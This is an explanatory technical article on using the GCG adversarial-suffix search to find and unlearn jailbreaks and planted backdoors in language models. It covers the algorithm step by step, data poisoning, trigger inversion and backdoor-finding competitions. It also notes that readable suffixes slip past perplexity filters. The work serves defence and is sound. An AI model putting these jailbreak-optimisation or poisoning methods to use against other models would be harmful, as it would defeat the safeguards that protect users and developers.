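# Using GCG Adversarial Suffixes to Unlearn Backdoors and Jailbreaks in Language Models

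## Hidden behaviours, triggers and the search-and-retrain method

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is a search algorithm that finds short strings of text that make a language model do something its developers trained it not to do. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as an attack on chatbots. Defenders have since used it to protect their own models by running the search, collecting the strings that work, and training the model further until those strings have no effect. The method applies to jailbreaks, which get past a model's refusals, and to backdoors, which somebody has hidden in a model during its training. The defender trains only on the strings the search found, and an attacker may have a different one, so the central question is how far the protection extends to other strings.

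### Tokens, loss and gradients

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It writes by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

The loss measures how far a model is from producing some chosen text. For language models it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that text, so a sentence with probability 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7 and a sentence with probability 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each of the numbers used to compute it. Training computes the gradient for the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and adjusts them to reduce the loss. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on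 a smaller, chosen set of examples. GCG keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient for the input, which it uses to shortlist token swaps to try.

### Jailbreaks, backdoors and their triggers

Suppose a company runs a chatbot about films and has fine-tuned it to refuse to give away endings. A jailbreak is an input that makes it reveal an ending anyway. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, usually by setting up a scenario that misled the model. An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens, found by optimisation, that achieves the same result when added after the request. Zou and colleagues keep the user's request unchanged and search for a suffix that makes the reply begin with an affirmative phrase, in this case "Sure, here is how the film ends", because a model that begins this way tends to continue with the answer.

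A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) formalises this as a model that draws its output from one distribution when the trigger is present and from its ordinary distribution otherwise. The Gaperon models, the English-French suite introduced in *Gaperon* (2025), contain a harmless backdoor that their developers planted deliberately, in which a nonsense phrase of three Latin words switches the output from English to French. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reproduces some of the training texts used to create it. In one, an English sentence about software "to store and analyze large volumes" is followed by the trigger and then continues in French with "de données". Without the trigger, the model keeps writing in English, so a tester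 who never enters the phrase sees no sign of the backdoor.

An attacker does not need many such texts. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reported that the number required hardly grows with model size. One of its pretraining sets contained 250 poisoned samples totalling about 420,000 tokens.

The usual measure of a trigger is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test inputs on which it produces the unwanted behaviour. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) measured a backdoor that makes a model switch to French. It appended the trigger to 1,000 ordinary texts, let the model write 25 tokens after each, and ran a language-identification program on the results. If 980 continuations were in French, the ASR would be 98%. Jailbreaks are harder to score because someone has to decide whether an answer really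 complied.

The planted trigger is the input feature that the maker of the backdoor chose. A found trigger is any string a search returns that sets off the behaviour, even if it differs from the planted one. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, rearranged the three Latin words that make up the trigger in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. The original order produced French 98.9% of the time, four other orders did so about 96% of the time, and the full reversal did so 69.8% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger can also work. In the smallest model they tested, a single token of the planted trigger set off the backdoor roughly half the time, though other models were much harder to set off.

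### Why the origin of a trigger matters

Jailbreak suffixes exist in ordinary models because training left gaps. The film company trained its chatbot to refuse the kinds of requests people write, but probably never showed it a request followed by twenty tokens of gibberish. A backdoor trigger exists because someone planted it. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinction between backdoors, which an attacker has to inject into a model, and ordinary adversarial attacks, which work on unmodified models.

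Their second test has held up less well. They wrote that an adversarial change to an image works only on that image, whereas a backdoor trigger works on any input. GCG showed that this distinction fails for text. Zou and colleagues used it to optimise a single suffix over many requests and several open models at once, and the suffix also worked on requests and commercial chatbots not used in the search. So a string that works on almost any input is no longer a sign that somebody planted it.

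This hardly matters for the film chatbot, because every suffix that works is a real gap and a useful training example. In a backdoored model, one phrase and its near variants matter far more than the rest, and the search may return something else. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*, when they used GCG on backdoored models that analyse program code. The search tended to return ordinary adversarial strings instead of the planted trigger, so they had to restrict where in the code it could look. In the French example, a search for text that makes a chat model answer in French could correctly return a request to answer in French. Retraining the model to ignore that request would damage it and leave the backdoor in place.

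### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs optimised to make it fail, so that it stops failing on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work starts from. For a training set of n examples it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\delta\in S}\ L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

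Here θ is the model's weights, x is an input, y is the correct output and L is the loss. The attacker's change to the input is δ, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. Summing over the n training pairs (x, y) and dividing by n gives an average. The inner step, the maximum, keeps the weights fixed and searches for the allowed change that gives the highest loss. The outer step, the minimum, changes the weights to reduce the loss on those worst inputs. In practice the two steps alternate, because changing the weights may also change which inputs are worst.

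Mądry and colleagues worked on image classifiers, where δ is a small change to the pixels. For the film chatbot, x is a request for an ending, δ is a suffix, x + δ is the request followed by the suffix, and y is a polite refusal. For the French backdoor, y is the normal English continuation and the worst δ is presumably the planted phrase. GCG approximates the inner step by looking for the suffix that makes a chosen bad output most likely, instead of the one that makes y least likely.

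If the value of the whole expression is low, no change in S can do much harm to a typical input. But this guarantee covers only attacks in S, and it holds only if the inner step finds the true maximum. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, so practical attacks only approximate it. Mądry and colleagues argued that the approximation is good enough for images. They ran their search from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images, and the runs ended at very similar losses, with no outliers. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their trained networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs.

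That argument transfers badly to text, because tokens can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁹⁰ possible values. Mądry and colleagues conceded that their experiments could not rule out isolated peaks, which are inputs far worse than anything nearby, and a planted trigger is close to being such a peak by design. The looseness that Kulumba and Bullwinkel found is encouraging because it gives the peak some width, though a search still has to come near it. Zou and colleagues were doubtful about defences of this type. They noted that hardly anyone in computer vision deploys them, since they take a lot of computation, lower ordinary accuracy and stop only a narrow class of attack.

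### From Neural Cleanse to GCG

Neural Cleanse combined search and retraining to defend against backdoors. A later survey, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), describes it as the first method to reconstruct a trigger. This step, now generally called trigger inversion, recovers a working trigger from the model itself, without the poisoned training data.

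Wang and colleagues studied image classifiers in which a small patch, such as a white square in the corner, made the model give any image the attacker's chosen label. For each label, they searched for the smallest patch that would make the model give that label to all other images. They suspected any label that needed an abnormally small patch. They then fine-tuned the model for a single pass over a clean sample, usually a tenth of the training data. They added the patch they had found to a fifth of the images in this sample and kept the correct labels.

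They measured the ASR of the planted trigger, which the defender would not have had. For comparison, they also retrained on clean images alone and, separately, with the planted trigger. The first four models below learned their backdoor from poisoned training data. The two Trojan models came from a different attack, which designs the trigger around particular neurons.

| Model | Before | Clean images only | Found trigger | Planted trigger |
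|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.90% | 93.37% | 0.57% | 0.29% |
| Traffic signs | 97.40% | 95.69% | 0.14% | 0.19% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 97.20% | 95.10% | 6.70% | 0.0% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 97.03% | 93.30% | 6.09% | 1.41% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 10.91% | 3.70% | 0.0% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Retraining on the found trigger worked in all six models, and almost as well as retraining on the real one. However, the table is weaker evidence than it seems about triggers nobody searched for. In the first four models, the found patch was in the same place as the planted one and looked roughly like it. In the Trojan models, it was elsewhere in the image and several times smaller, but retraining on clean images alone had already removed most or all of the backdoor's effect. So no row shows a found trigger that was very unlike the planted one and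 clearly responsible for removing the backdoor.

They also tried switching off neurons on Trojan Square instead of retraining, and used the found trigger to choose which ones. With 30% of the neurons switched off, the found trigger's ASR fell to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who could test only the found trigger would have thought the model nearly clean.

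They also planted nine white squares in different positions, all leading to the same label. One round of search and retraining found and patched only one. Three rounds brought all nine below 5%, which suggests that some of the protection spread from one square to others, although the squares differed only in position.

Applying this method to language models required a search that could handle tokens, and earlier automatic searches had mostly struggled. Zou and colleagues used GCG to make Vicuna, an open chat model, produce the exact target text in 88% of 100 cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt, the closest earlier method. Sun and colleagues then used GCG for trigger inversion, followed by retraining. On models that detect defective code, they cut the average ASR of one backdoor attack from 99.76% to 2.64%, with almost no loss of accuracy. By late 2026, *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive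 Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) described unlearning as a widely adopted way to deal with backdoors.

### Three meanings of unlearning

The word "unlearning" causes some trouble, because researchers use it for at least three different jobs.

Behavioural unlearning is retraining a model so that a trigger no longer produces the unwanted behaviour. Bouger and colleagues did this by inserting the trigger into ordinary English texts and leaving the English continuations unchanged, which teaches the model to ignore the trigger.

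Knowledge unlearning means retraining a model so that it no longer shows knowledge of a chosen subject, such as the rules of chess. It needs no trigger, and researchers typically judge it by whether the model now fails questions on the subject.

Deleting a training example's influence is a stricter goal. The altered model should be indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one trained from scratch on the same data minus a precisely specified part. Much of the demand for this is legal. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) traces it to rules such as the European right to have personal data erased, and adds that many methods meant to remove information might only suppress it. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that the term "machine unlearning" should be kept for deletion alone, because a model can stop giving an answer without coming to resemble one that never saw the data.

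Their complaint has some merit for backdoors. A model trained without the poisoned texts would have no special response to the Latin phrase in any word order. Behavioural unlearning trains a model to ignore certain strings, and the defender has to test whether it also ignores their variants. But defenders often have no other choice, because they cannot specify F without the poisoned texts.

### What the defender needs

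GCG needs the model's weights to compute gradients, so customers who can reach a model only through a company's interface can't run the search. The defender also needs enough computing power for the search and retraining, and some clean data, both to run the search over a variety of inputs and to preserve the model's ordinary abilities during retraining. Wang and colleagues assumed roughly these resources. Sun and colleagues assumed full access to the model and a few clean samples, with no knowledge of the trigger or the output it causes.

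A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's target output can still search for the trigger in a classifier by trying every label. For a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, the full Neural Cleanse search took 5.2 hours on one graphics card. A language model has no such list of outputs, so the defender has to give the search some bad output to aim for. The two problems differ here too, because someone defending the film chatbot knows what failure looks like, while someone who has downloaded a model of uncertain origin may not, and would have little reason to test for a sudden switch into French.

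Bullwinkel and colleagues studied that harder case, in which they had only the model's files and knew neither the trigger nor the behaviour. They judged it infeasible to search the whole vocabulary, and instead prompted the model to repeat poisoned training examples it had memorised, then looked for triggers in them. Their scanner detects backdoors but does not remove them.

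## How GCG searches for a trigger

GCG starts from a meaningless suffix, often a row of exclamation marks, and changes one token at a time. At each step it uses the gradient to estimate which changes might help, runs the model on a random sample of them, and keeps the one that worked best. The method is "greedy" because it always keeps the best change it just tested, and "coordinate" refers to changing a single position. Zou and colleagues published it in 2023, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still describes the loop in the same terms.

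### The target and the loss

The number that the search tries to reduce is the loss on the target opening, which for the film chatbot is "Sure, here is how the film ends". Written out token by token, it is:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y_1,\dots,y_H \mid x, s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid x, s, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Here s is the suffix, x is the request and the fixed text the chat program puts around it, and y₁ to y_H are the tokens of the target. Suppose a target had only three tokens, starting with "Sure", and their probabilities were 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Their product is 0.081, which gives a loss of about 2.5, and 2.3 of that comes from the first token. In a case like this, the suffix mostly has to make "Sure" more likely.

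Zou and colleagues considered using a complete answer as the target but rejected it because it would fix one wording when the model might be more likely to produce many others, and it would tie the suffix to a single request. They also rejected using just the first word, because the suffix could then succeed by replacing the request. For example, a suffix meaning "never mind, tell me a joke" would make "Sure" very likely but reveal nothing about the film. Repeating the request in the target mostly prevents this.

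The opening is only a proxy for what the attacker wants. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) reports attacks in which the model agreed to help and then refused in the next sentence. A low loss therefore does not prove that a suffix works, so someone has to read or score the full reply.

### From the gradient to a shortlist

A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 640,000 single-token changes. Testing all of them at every step would take too long, so GCG uses the gradient to choose which to try.

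Tokens can't change by small amounts, so taking a gradient with respect to them requires a workaround. *HotFlip* (2017), an attack that swapped characters to confuse text classifiers, used one-hot vectors. A one-hot vector has an entry for every item in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the item in use and 0 everywhere else. In a vocabulary of five words, the fourth word is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and multiplying the one-hot vector by the table of embeddings selects the row for that token. The multiplication also works with fractions, so the loss has a gradient for every entry, including those for tokens that are not in the suffix.

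Write g(j, v) for the gradient entry of word v at position j of the suffix. The predicted loss after replacing the current word c with v is then:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{predicted}} = \mathcal{L}(s) + g(j,v) - g(j,c)$$

A single gradient computation gives this prediction for every word at every position. One step of GCG then goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for the current suffix.
2. At each position, shortlist the k words with the most negative gradient entries.
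3. Make B copies of the current suffix. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its word with a random one from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on every copy and calculate its true loss.
5. Make the copy with the lowest true loss the new current suffix.

The search repeats these steps for a set number of iterations. Step 5 compares the copies only with one another, so the loss can go up if every copy is worse than the suffix they came from. It is therefore sensible to record the best suffix so far. Many implementations also discard any copy that would split into different tokens when typed in as text, because the model would then receive an input the search had not tested.

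### A worked example

Suppose the whole vocabulary is *apple*, *brick*, *cloud*, *drum* and *eel*, and the two-word suffix starts as "drum drum". Its loss is 4.0, so the film chatbot begins with the target opening about 1.8% of the time. The gradient entry for *drum* is 0.9 at the first position and 0.6 at the second. The entry for *apple* at the first position is −0.5, so the predicted loss for "apple drum" is 4.0 − 0.5 − 0.9 = 2.6. With k = 2 and B = 3, one step might look like this (all numbers are invented).

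| New suffix | Gradient entry | Predicted loss | True loss | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple drum | −0.5 | 2.6 | 4.3 | shortlisted and tested |
| brick drum | 0.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 | shortlisted and tested |
| cloud drum | 0.8 | 3.9 | 3.8 | not shortlisted |
| eel drum | 1.4 | 4.5 | 4.7 | not shortlisted |
| drum apple | 0.3 | 3.7 | 3.9 | not shortlisted |
| drum brick | −0.5 | 2.9 | 2.5 | shortlisted, tested and kept |
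| drum cloud | −0.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 | shortlisted but not drawn |
| drum eel | 1.0 | 4.4 | 2.1 | not shortlisted |

The swap to "apple drum" makes the suffix worse, although the gradient ranked it best. GCG avoids this mistake by running the model on all three copies and choosing "drum brick", which raises the probability of the target opening to about 8%. It then computes a new gradient, since the old predictions apply only to "drum drum".

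The best swap, "drum eel", never reaches the shortlist. GCG calculates the true loss only for the copies it tests, so it cannot detect the miss. The search can also miss combinations. If "eel apple" had a loss of 0.3 but worked only with both words present, "eel drum" and "drum apple" might each look like poor choices, and the search would probably never reach "eel apple".

### How much the gradient helps

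The predictions go wrong because they treat the loss as changing linearly between one token and another. *GlitchMiner* (2024) points out that this kind of approximation is most accurate close to its starting point. Swapping a token jumps to another point, and *Faster-GCG* (2024) shows that the error depends on how far apart the two tokens' embeddings are.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how noisy the gradient's predictions are. They used GCG to search for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, rather than text that makes the model produce a target sentence. For 50 features, they generated new candidate swaps and tested which ones helped. Among the swaps GCG had shortlisted, the helpful ones were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking, though the largest improvements came disproportionately from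 near the top. When they instead drew candidates from the model's predictions of likely words, they found many helpful swaps that the gradient had ranked near the bottom, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens.

The exact test in step 4 therefore accounts for much of GCG's performance. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) gave 14 search methods the same amount of computation on four open models and ranked them by the lowest loss they reached. A version of HotFlip that accepted the gradient's top choice without an exact test did significantly worse than all the others. RAL, which replaces the gradient with random numbers but still tests its candidates, had an average rank of about 5, close to GCG's 4.5.

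The gradient still seems to help. RAL is a version of PAL, a method that makes small changes to GCG and does use the gradient, and PAL had an average rank of about 3. Ben-Tov and Sharif counted a difference of 1.48 places as statistically significant. PAL and RAL also test different numbers of candidates per step, so the gradient may not explain the whole difference in rank. The gradient doesn't have to be accurate, and *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) relies on this when it replaces GCG's gradient with a predicted one and keeps the exact test.

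### What a search costs

Zou and colleagues used a suffix of 20 tokens, a shortlist of 256 tokens per position and 512 copies per step, and ran the search for 500 steps. The shortlists at each step contain 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps, of which GCG tests about a tenth. Testing a copy takes one forward pass, which is one run of the model on one input, so a full search takes 512 × 500 = 256,000 forward passes. The 500 gradient computations add very little to the total compute.

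Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, counted 513,000 model evaluations for a search that used two models at once, which matches these settings once gradient computations are included. They estimated that GCG takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as a typical attack on an image classifier. Adversarial training is practical for images partly because an attack can be produced with one to five gradient computations.

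How long a search takes depends heavily on the software. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran 500 steps against a model with 12 billion parameters on one workstation graphics card. Their code took about 60 minutes on average and a popular earlier implementation took about 149, although both ran the same algorithm and reached similar losses. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reported an average of 12 hours per string on a data-centre card. The search was also harder against adversarially trained models, and sometimes needed longer suffixes, more steps or a hand-written starting point.

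At an hour each, a thousand training suffixes would take one GPU about six weeks to find. Min-max training takes even longer because it requires new searches as the weights change. Later attempts to train chat models against suffixes had to find ways to avoid this much computation.

### One suffix for many requests

Zou and colleagues changed the search slightly to make a single suffix work on many requests, each with its own target opening. The search scales the gradients from each request so that no single request dominates, then adds them up to make the shortlists. To choose the best copy, it adds up the losses across the requests.

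"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" found that adding requests one at a time worked better than including them all from the start. The search begins with one request and adds the second only when it has a suffix that works on the first. It adds the third when the suffix works on both, and so on. For the film chatbot, the search would first look for a suffix that gets the ending of one film, then for one that gets the endings of two. With 25 requests, a run of 500 steps needs up to 6.4 million forward passes.

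The resulting suffixes also worked on most of 100 requests that the search had not used. They succeeded on 98% of these requests with Vicuna and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model that was harder to jailbreak. Searching over many requests at once also improved results on the training requests themselves. On Llama-2, the shared suffix worked on 88% of its 25 training requests, while separate searches for individual requests succeeded 56% of the time. The shared search used much more computation, which may account for some of that difference.

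The search can also add up losses from several models, as long as they divide text into the same tokens. Zou and colleagues used this method to make the suffixes that worked on commercial chatbots. Success on other models rose during roughly the first half of a run and then started to fall, even as the loss on the original models continued to decrease slightly, which suggests that the suffix was becoming too specialised to those models. Defenders have the same problem, because a suffix that fits one version of a model very closely may be a poor example of what other attackers will find.

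### GCG and AutoPrompt

GCG is a small modification of *AutoPrompt* (2020), which searched for words that would elicit factual knowledge from a language model. Both methods use the gradient to shortlist candidates and then test them. At each step, AutoPrompt considers replacements at only one position, chosen in advance, while GCG spreads the same number of tests over all positions.

In the worked example, AutoPrompt might have chosen the first position. The best swap on its shortlist would then have been "brick drum", with a loss of 3.4, and it could not have reached "drum brick" until a later step. Such delays add up over hundreds of steps. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same settings, so this difference accounts for GCG's lead on Vicuna, where it produced the exact target string 88% of the time and AutoPrompt 25%. On Llama-2, the figures were 57% and 3%. Two other methods, which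 optimise in a continuous space and convert the result back into tokens, produced none of the strings on either model.

The gap was much smaller on an easier task, in which any real attempt to comply counted as a success. On Vicuna, GCG succeeded on 99% of individual requests and AutoPrompt on 95%. GCG's advantage in the 2023 results was therefore large for controlling the exact output and smaller for getting past the refusals of a weakly protected model. Both models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence of how well plain GCG works against current ones.

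### Why suffixes work, and why some work better than others

Zou and colleagues showed that GCG works but did not explain what the suffixes do inside the model. To investigate this, Ben-Tov and colleagues tried 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 on 741 requests. Although each suffix had been optimised for a single request, most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

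Ben-Tov and colleagues traced the effect to a few fixed tokens that a chat program inserts between the user's message and the model's reply to mark where the reply begins. A language model passes information from earlier tokens to later ones through a mechanism called attention, so these tokens take in information about everything before them. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to these tokens in 1,000 successful attacks, nearly all the attacks failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text, such as the beginning of the reply, had only an occasional effect.

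To check whether the suffix was needed only to produce the word "Sure", they supplied the affirmative opening themselves and repeated the experiment. For most suffixes, blocking the same connection still stopped more than 60% of the attacks. They also tried the reverse, taking failed attacks and replacing what attention delivered to the fixed tokens with the values from successful attacks on the same requests. Most of the failures turned into successes. Much of the suffix's effect is therefore in place before the model writes its first word.

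They then measured how much each part of the input contributes to the last of these tokens. GCG suffixes contributed at least 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including hand-written jailbreaks. The request's contribution shrank to almost nothing in the model's later layers. This suggests that a refusal depends on information about the request reaching those tokens, and that a strong suffix displaces that information.

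The same measurement partly explains why some suffixes are stronger than others. Suffixes that dominated these tokens more tended to work on more requests. The correlation was 0.55 at the layer where the link was strongest, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. The pattern held even among attacks that had ended in a refusal, so it is not simply a by-product of success.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, made 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on each of four models. They compared the suffixes with each model's refusal direction, the difference between its average internal state on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Suffixes that pushed the state further away from refusal worked on more requests, and requests that started out less aligned with refusal were easier to jailbreak.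 How similar two requests were in meaning hardly predicted whether a suffix for one would work on the other. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others, so a defender who tests each suffix only on its own request will throw away some useful ones.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also turned their finding into a defence that needs no retraining. It takes the strongest 1% of the attention contributions from the user's message to the fixed tokens and reduces them to a tenth of their size. This cut the success rate of a set of attacks from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1, and lowered scores on tests of general ability by at most about two points. The suffixes were made against the unprotected models, so an attacker who ran the search with the defence switched on might do better.

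These studies offer some hope that retraining a model against some suffixes could weaken others, since suffixes that look nothing alike may work through the same few tokens. Neither study tested this by retraining a model, and both looked at jailbreaks rather than planted backdoors, which could work in an entirely different way.

### Improvements since 2023

GCG now has dozens of variants, and the most successful ones in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison are very similar to it. PAL slightly changes how GCG samples candidates, and MAC reuses information from earlier gradients. Both outperformed GCG, although only PAL's lead was statistically significant. Ben-Tov and Sharif found a similar ranking when they reduced the computing budget and when they measured jailbreak success instead of loss.

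Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breadth Beats Depth* that one long greedy search often settles too early on a poor path. They ran several short searches, continued only the promising ones, and got higher success rates in less time. In *Claudini* (2026), AI coding agents designed search algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents mostly recombined parts of those methods.

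The choice of target also matters. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that changing the loss function brought no consistent benefit, but replacing the standard affirmative opening with text closer to what the model itself would write made suffixes work on noticeably more requests. Many safety benchmarks still use the original GCG, so they test defences against an attack that was already out of date by 2026.

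### What this means for a defender

GCG is useful to a defender who has the model's weights. The search needs no examples of earlier attacks, works on any output the defender can write down as a target, and returns strings that can be added directly to a training set. The need for gradients is less of an obstacle now that RAL gets similar results from the probabilities the model assigns to the target text, but most companies that sell access to a chatbot do not reveal those probabilities either.

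The strings are usually gibberish that mixes word fragments, punctuation and several languages, so they are easy to spot. Jain and colleagues tested a filter that rejects improbable text, and it caught every GCG attack on four of five models and 99% on the fifth. It also rejected about one in ten ordinary prompts, which is too many for a filter that blocks prompts outright. When they changed the search to produce more natural text, the attack's success rate dropped sharply.

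*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to propose the replacement tokens. The resulting attacks were readable, and filters caught them less often. A model that has seen only gibberish suffixes in training has not been trained on attacks like these, and may have learned only to refuse gibberish.

GCG's randomness causes a further difficulty, because a search that finds nothing might have succeeded on another run from the same starting point. Cardoso and colleagues ran the search repeatedly from the same text and found that the results often differed, some being much better than others. The typical gap between the best and worst runs was a fifth of the strongest activation they could find in ordinary text. Ball and colleagues got their 100 different suffixes for each request by changing only the random seed. This variety is useful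 to a defender collecting training examples, because repeated runs give a wider sample of the strings that work.

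## Choosing a search target and recognising a planted trigger

A GCG search needs a target output, so the less a defender knows about a backdoor, the more work they have to do before starting the search. Once the search finds a suffix that produces that output, the defender still has to determine whether the suffix is related to the planted trigger.

### Searching for a known output

GCG is simplest to apply when the defender has the backdoor's exact output, perhaps from a user's complaint, and can use that text as the target. The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 tested this case on Pythia, a family of open models. The organisers planted triggers, gave entrants the exact texts that the triggers produced, and asked them to find the triggers.

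*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports how often each method's submitted strings made the model produce the target, and their recall, which measures how much wording they shared with the planted triggers. The winning team used GCG and produced the target 98.7% of the time, but its recall was only 0.167. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that random sentences of the same kind as the planted triggers have a recall of about 0.14, because short runs of words match by accident. GCG therefore found a working string almost every time but recovered almost nothing of the planted triggers.

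A baseline version of GCG produced the target only 6.8% of the time, with a recall of 0.109. The winning team's search produced the target far more often but did not get much closer to the planted triggers. Knowing the exact output is of limited help in finding a trigger, because many different inputs can lead a model to the same sentence.

Inversion has a better record at the easier task of detecting whether a model has a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, rates trigger inversion's performance as acceptable in more than half of the programme's test rounds. It also says these methods often need a lot of computation and careful tuning.

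### Searching for a kind of behaviour

Often the defender can describe the bad behaviour but doesn't know the exact words the model would produce. For example, the defender may worry that some phrase makes the film chatbot give away any ending. The defender could write a typical opening for such a reply and use it as the target, as in an ordinary GCG attack, or search for strings that make the usual refusal less likely. The defender could also let the model write whole replies and have a second model score them. This comes closest to measuring what the defender cares about, but GCG can't use the score directly because there is no usable gradient from a score on finished text back to the trigger's tokens.

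Entrants tried all of these in a contest at SaTML 2024, a conference on machine learning security. For the contest, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024, *Competition Report*) trained five copies of Llama-2 7B to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned 25% of the human feedback data used in that training. In the poisoned examples, a secret string followed the request and the feedback favoured the harmful answer. Each model ended up with a universal trigger, a string that switched off refusals when added to any request. Some of the five triggers were English phrases written without spaces, and one was a jumble of digits and punctuation.

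Entrants received the models, 42,000 training examples without the triggers, and a reward model, which reads a question and an answer and returns a number that is higher for safer answers. For each of the five models they submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens. The string could not contain instructions of its own, and it could not simply make the model repeat one harmful sentence. The organisers then added the strings to 2,300 private test questions and computed:

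$$\text{score}=\sum_{j=1}^{5}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q\in D} r\big(q,\;M_j(q+t_j)\big)$$

Here D is the set of test questions, M_j is one of the five models, t_j is the string submitted for it, and r is the reward. A lower score means more harmful answers.

There were 12 valid submissions. The three that won awards appear below, with the planted triggers and the untouched questions for comparison.

| Submission | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
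|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted triggers | −12.02 | −7.14 | −5.88 | −5.18 | −7.52 | −37.73 |
| TML | −6.98 | −6.97 | −5.65 | −7.09 | −6.73 | −33.41 |
| Krystof Mitka | −5.77 | −6.48 | −4.94 | −5.18 | −7.33 | −29.70 |
| Cod | −6.09 | −5.05 | −4.75 | −4.86 | 0.30 | −20.45 |
| No trigger | 2.74 | 2.50 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 1.77 | 12.05 |

The next four teams had totals between −19.1 and −11.6. The last five had totals between 0.4 and 12.7, and two of them had almost no effect on any model.

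TML, the winning team, used random search, changing one token at a time and keeping the change if the reward fell. This is very slow with about 32,000 possible tokens, so the team first shortened the list. Trigger tokens appear unusually often in poisoned training data, so their embeddings should move further during training than those of other tokens. All five models started from the same base, so the team could compare their embeddings directly. For each model, it kept only the tokens whose embeddings differed strongly from those in all four other models. This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for model 1.

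Models 1 and 4 usually refused in nearly the same words. For these models, TML borrowed GCG's use of gradients, computing the gradient for making that refusal less likely and limiting the random search to the 1,024 tokens with the most negative entries.

Krystof Mitka also compared embeddings, but looked only at tokens made of ordinary keyboard characters, then tried to put the most suspicious ones in order. For model 5, Mitka found four fragments of an English slogan and guessed the rest. Mitka then compared how differently the five models represented each possible sequence internally, to choose among the orders without running the reward model on each.

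Cod kept a pool of the five best strings and repeatedly mutated, recombined and re-ranked them. The team searched for strings that made the first few tokens of harmful answers more likely, using answers from an older poisoned model as targets. GCG was one of the steps for improving a string, and it produced the largest gains.

The two best entries compared embeddings across copies of a model that differed only in their backdoors. Rando and colleagues point out that a defender is unlikely to have such copies. They also used a high poisoning rate to make the backdoors strong, although earlier work had found 5% to be enough. Cod's entry, which failed completely on model 5, is a better guide to what a defender with GCG could expect because it didn't use the other copies.

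### A found trigger stronger than the planted one

On model 4, TML's gradient-guided string scored −7.09, while the planted trigger scored −5.18. According to Rando and colleagues, the two had no token in common. Mitka recovered the planted trigger exactly. A defender who had both strings and assumed that the stronger one, TML's, was the planted trigger would have been wrong.

Rando and colleagues write that this was the only submission to beat a planted trigger, but their leaderboard lists a second one for the same model. A team called A_struggling_day scored −6.02, also with a string that looks nothing like the planted one.

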